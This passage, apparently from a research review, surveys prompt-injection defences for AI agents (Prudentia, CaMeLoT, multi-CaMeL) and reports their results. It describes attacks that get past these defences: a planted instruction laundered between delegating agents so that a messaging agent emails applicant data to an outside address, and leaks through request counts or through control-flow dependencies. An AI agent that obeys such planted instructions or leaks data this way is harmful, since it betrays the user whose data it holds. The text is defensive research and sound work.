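By this measure, even a simple system of labels and policies reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no approvals. It needed no approvals on the web-agent benchmark WASP, where the next step never depends on the text.

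Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, vouching for the email once replaces ten approvals. This is reasonable for a short email, but nobody is likely to read an 80-page contract closely enough to find an instruction planted on page 60. The length of the document therefore weakens the defence when the user has to detect the attack. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them, so their results don't show how often people would vouch for a document that contains a planted instruction.

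### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time while the plan is running, so an agent may spend an hour on a plan before reaching a last step that breaks a rule. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, September 2026) adds a check before the first tool call. It translates the plan into a diagram of possible states and steps, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for any path that breaks a rule.

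They write the rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{close or escalate ticket}))$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". The second rule requires something to happen later in the plan, and CaMeL's policies can't naturally express that kind of requirement.

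Under the first rule, the checker would reject the surveyor plan before the assistant opened the contract, because the recipient comes from the reading model. It would then return the path that broke the rule so the planning model could fix the plan, perhaps by looking up the surveyor in the user's contacts. The checker examines only the plan, so longer documents don't make checking harder.

The check can't use facts that emerge only while the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies and left the rest to CaMeL. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, both systems wrongly blocked the same 17 tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

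In a separate test on a security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express, so the test shows what the new rules can cover but not how often a real attack would break them.

### When one agent instructs another

An agent that delegates work can turn untrusted text back into an instruction. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could search a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and the third directed the other two. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

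The first two steps worked as intended. The database agent returned the text as data, and the directing agent's planning model never received it. But the directing agent's program then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

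Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels as they pass between agents, and the receiving agent's planning model gets only their names.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5, so they were too weak to show how much the defences help the newest models. They also ran CaMeL without any data-flow policies, so the test measured how well the plan was protected but not whether an attacker could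 substitute a false address.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points on those two models. Most failures occurred because the agents had committed to a plan before reading any data. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the fixed program continued unchanged.

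### What the labels miss

Labels follow values, but information can also escape through an agent's actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number. No request contains the number, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the requests. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues say that full protection would in effect stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

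A value can also keep a trusted label after untrusted text has influenced it. Suppose a plan sets a delivery day to Monday and changes it to Friday if a supplier's document says the order is urgent. If the document doesn't say so, the day stays Monday and may keep its trusted label, even though the supplier's text determined the outcome. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw, so in some cases it may still let untrusted data influence an instruction to another agent.
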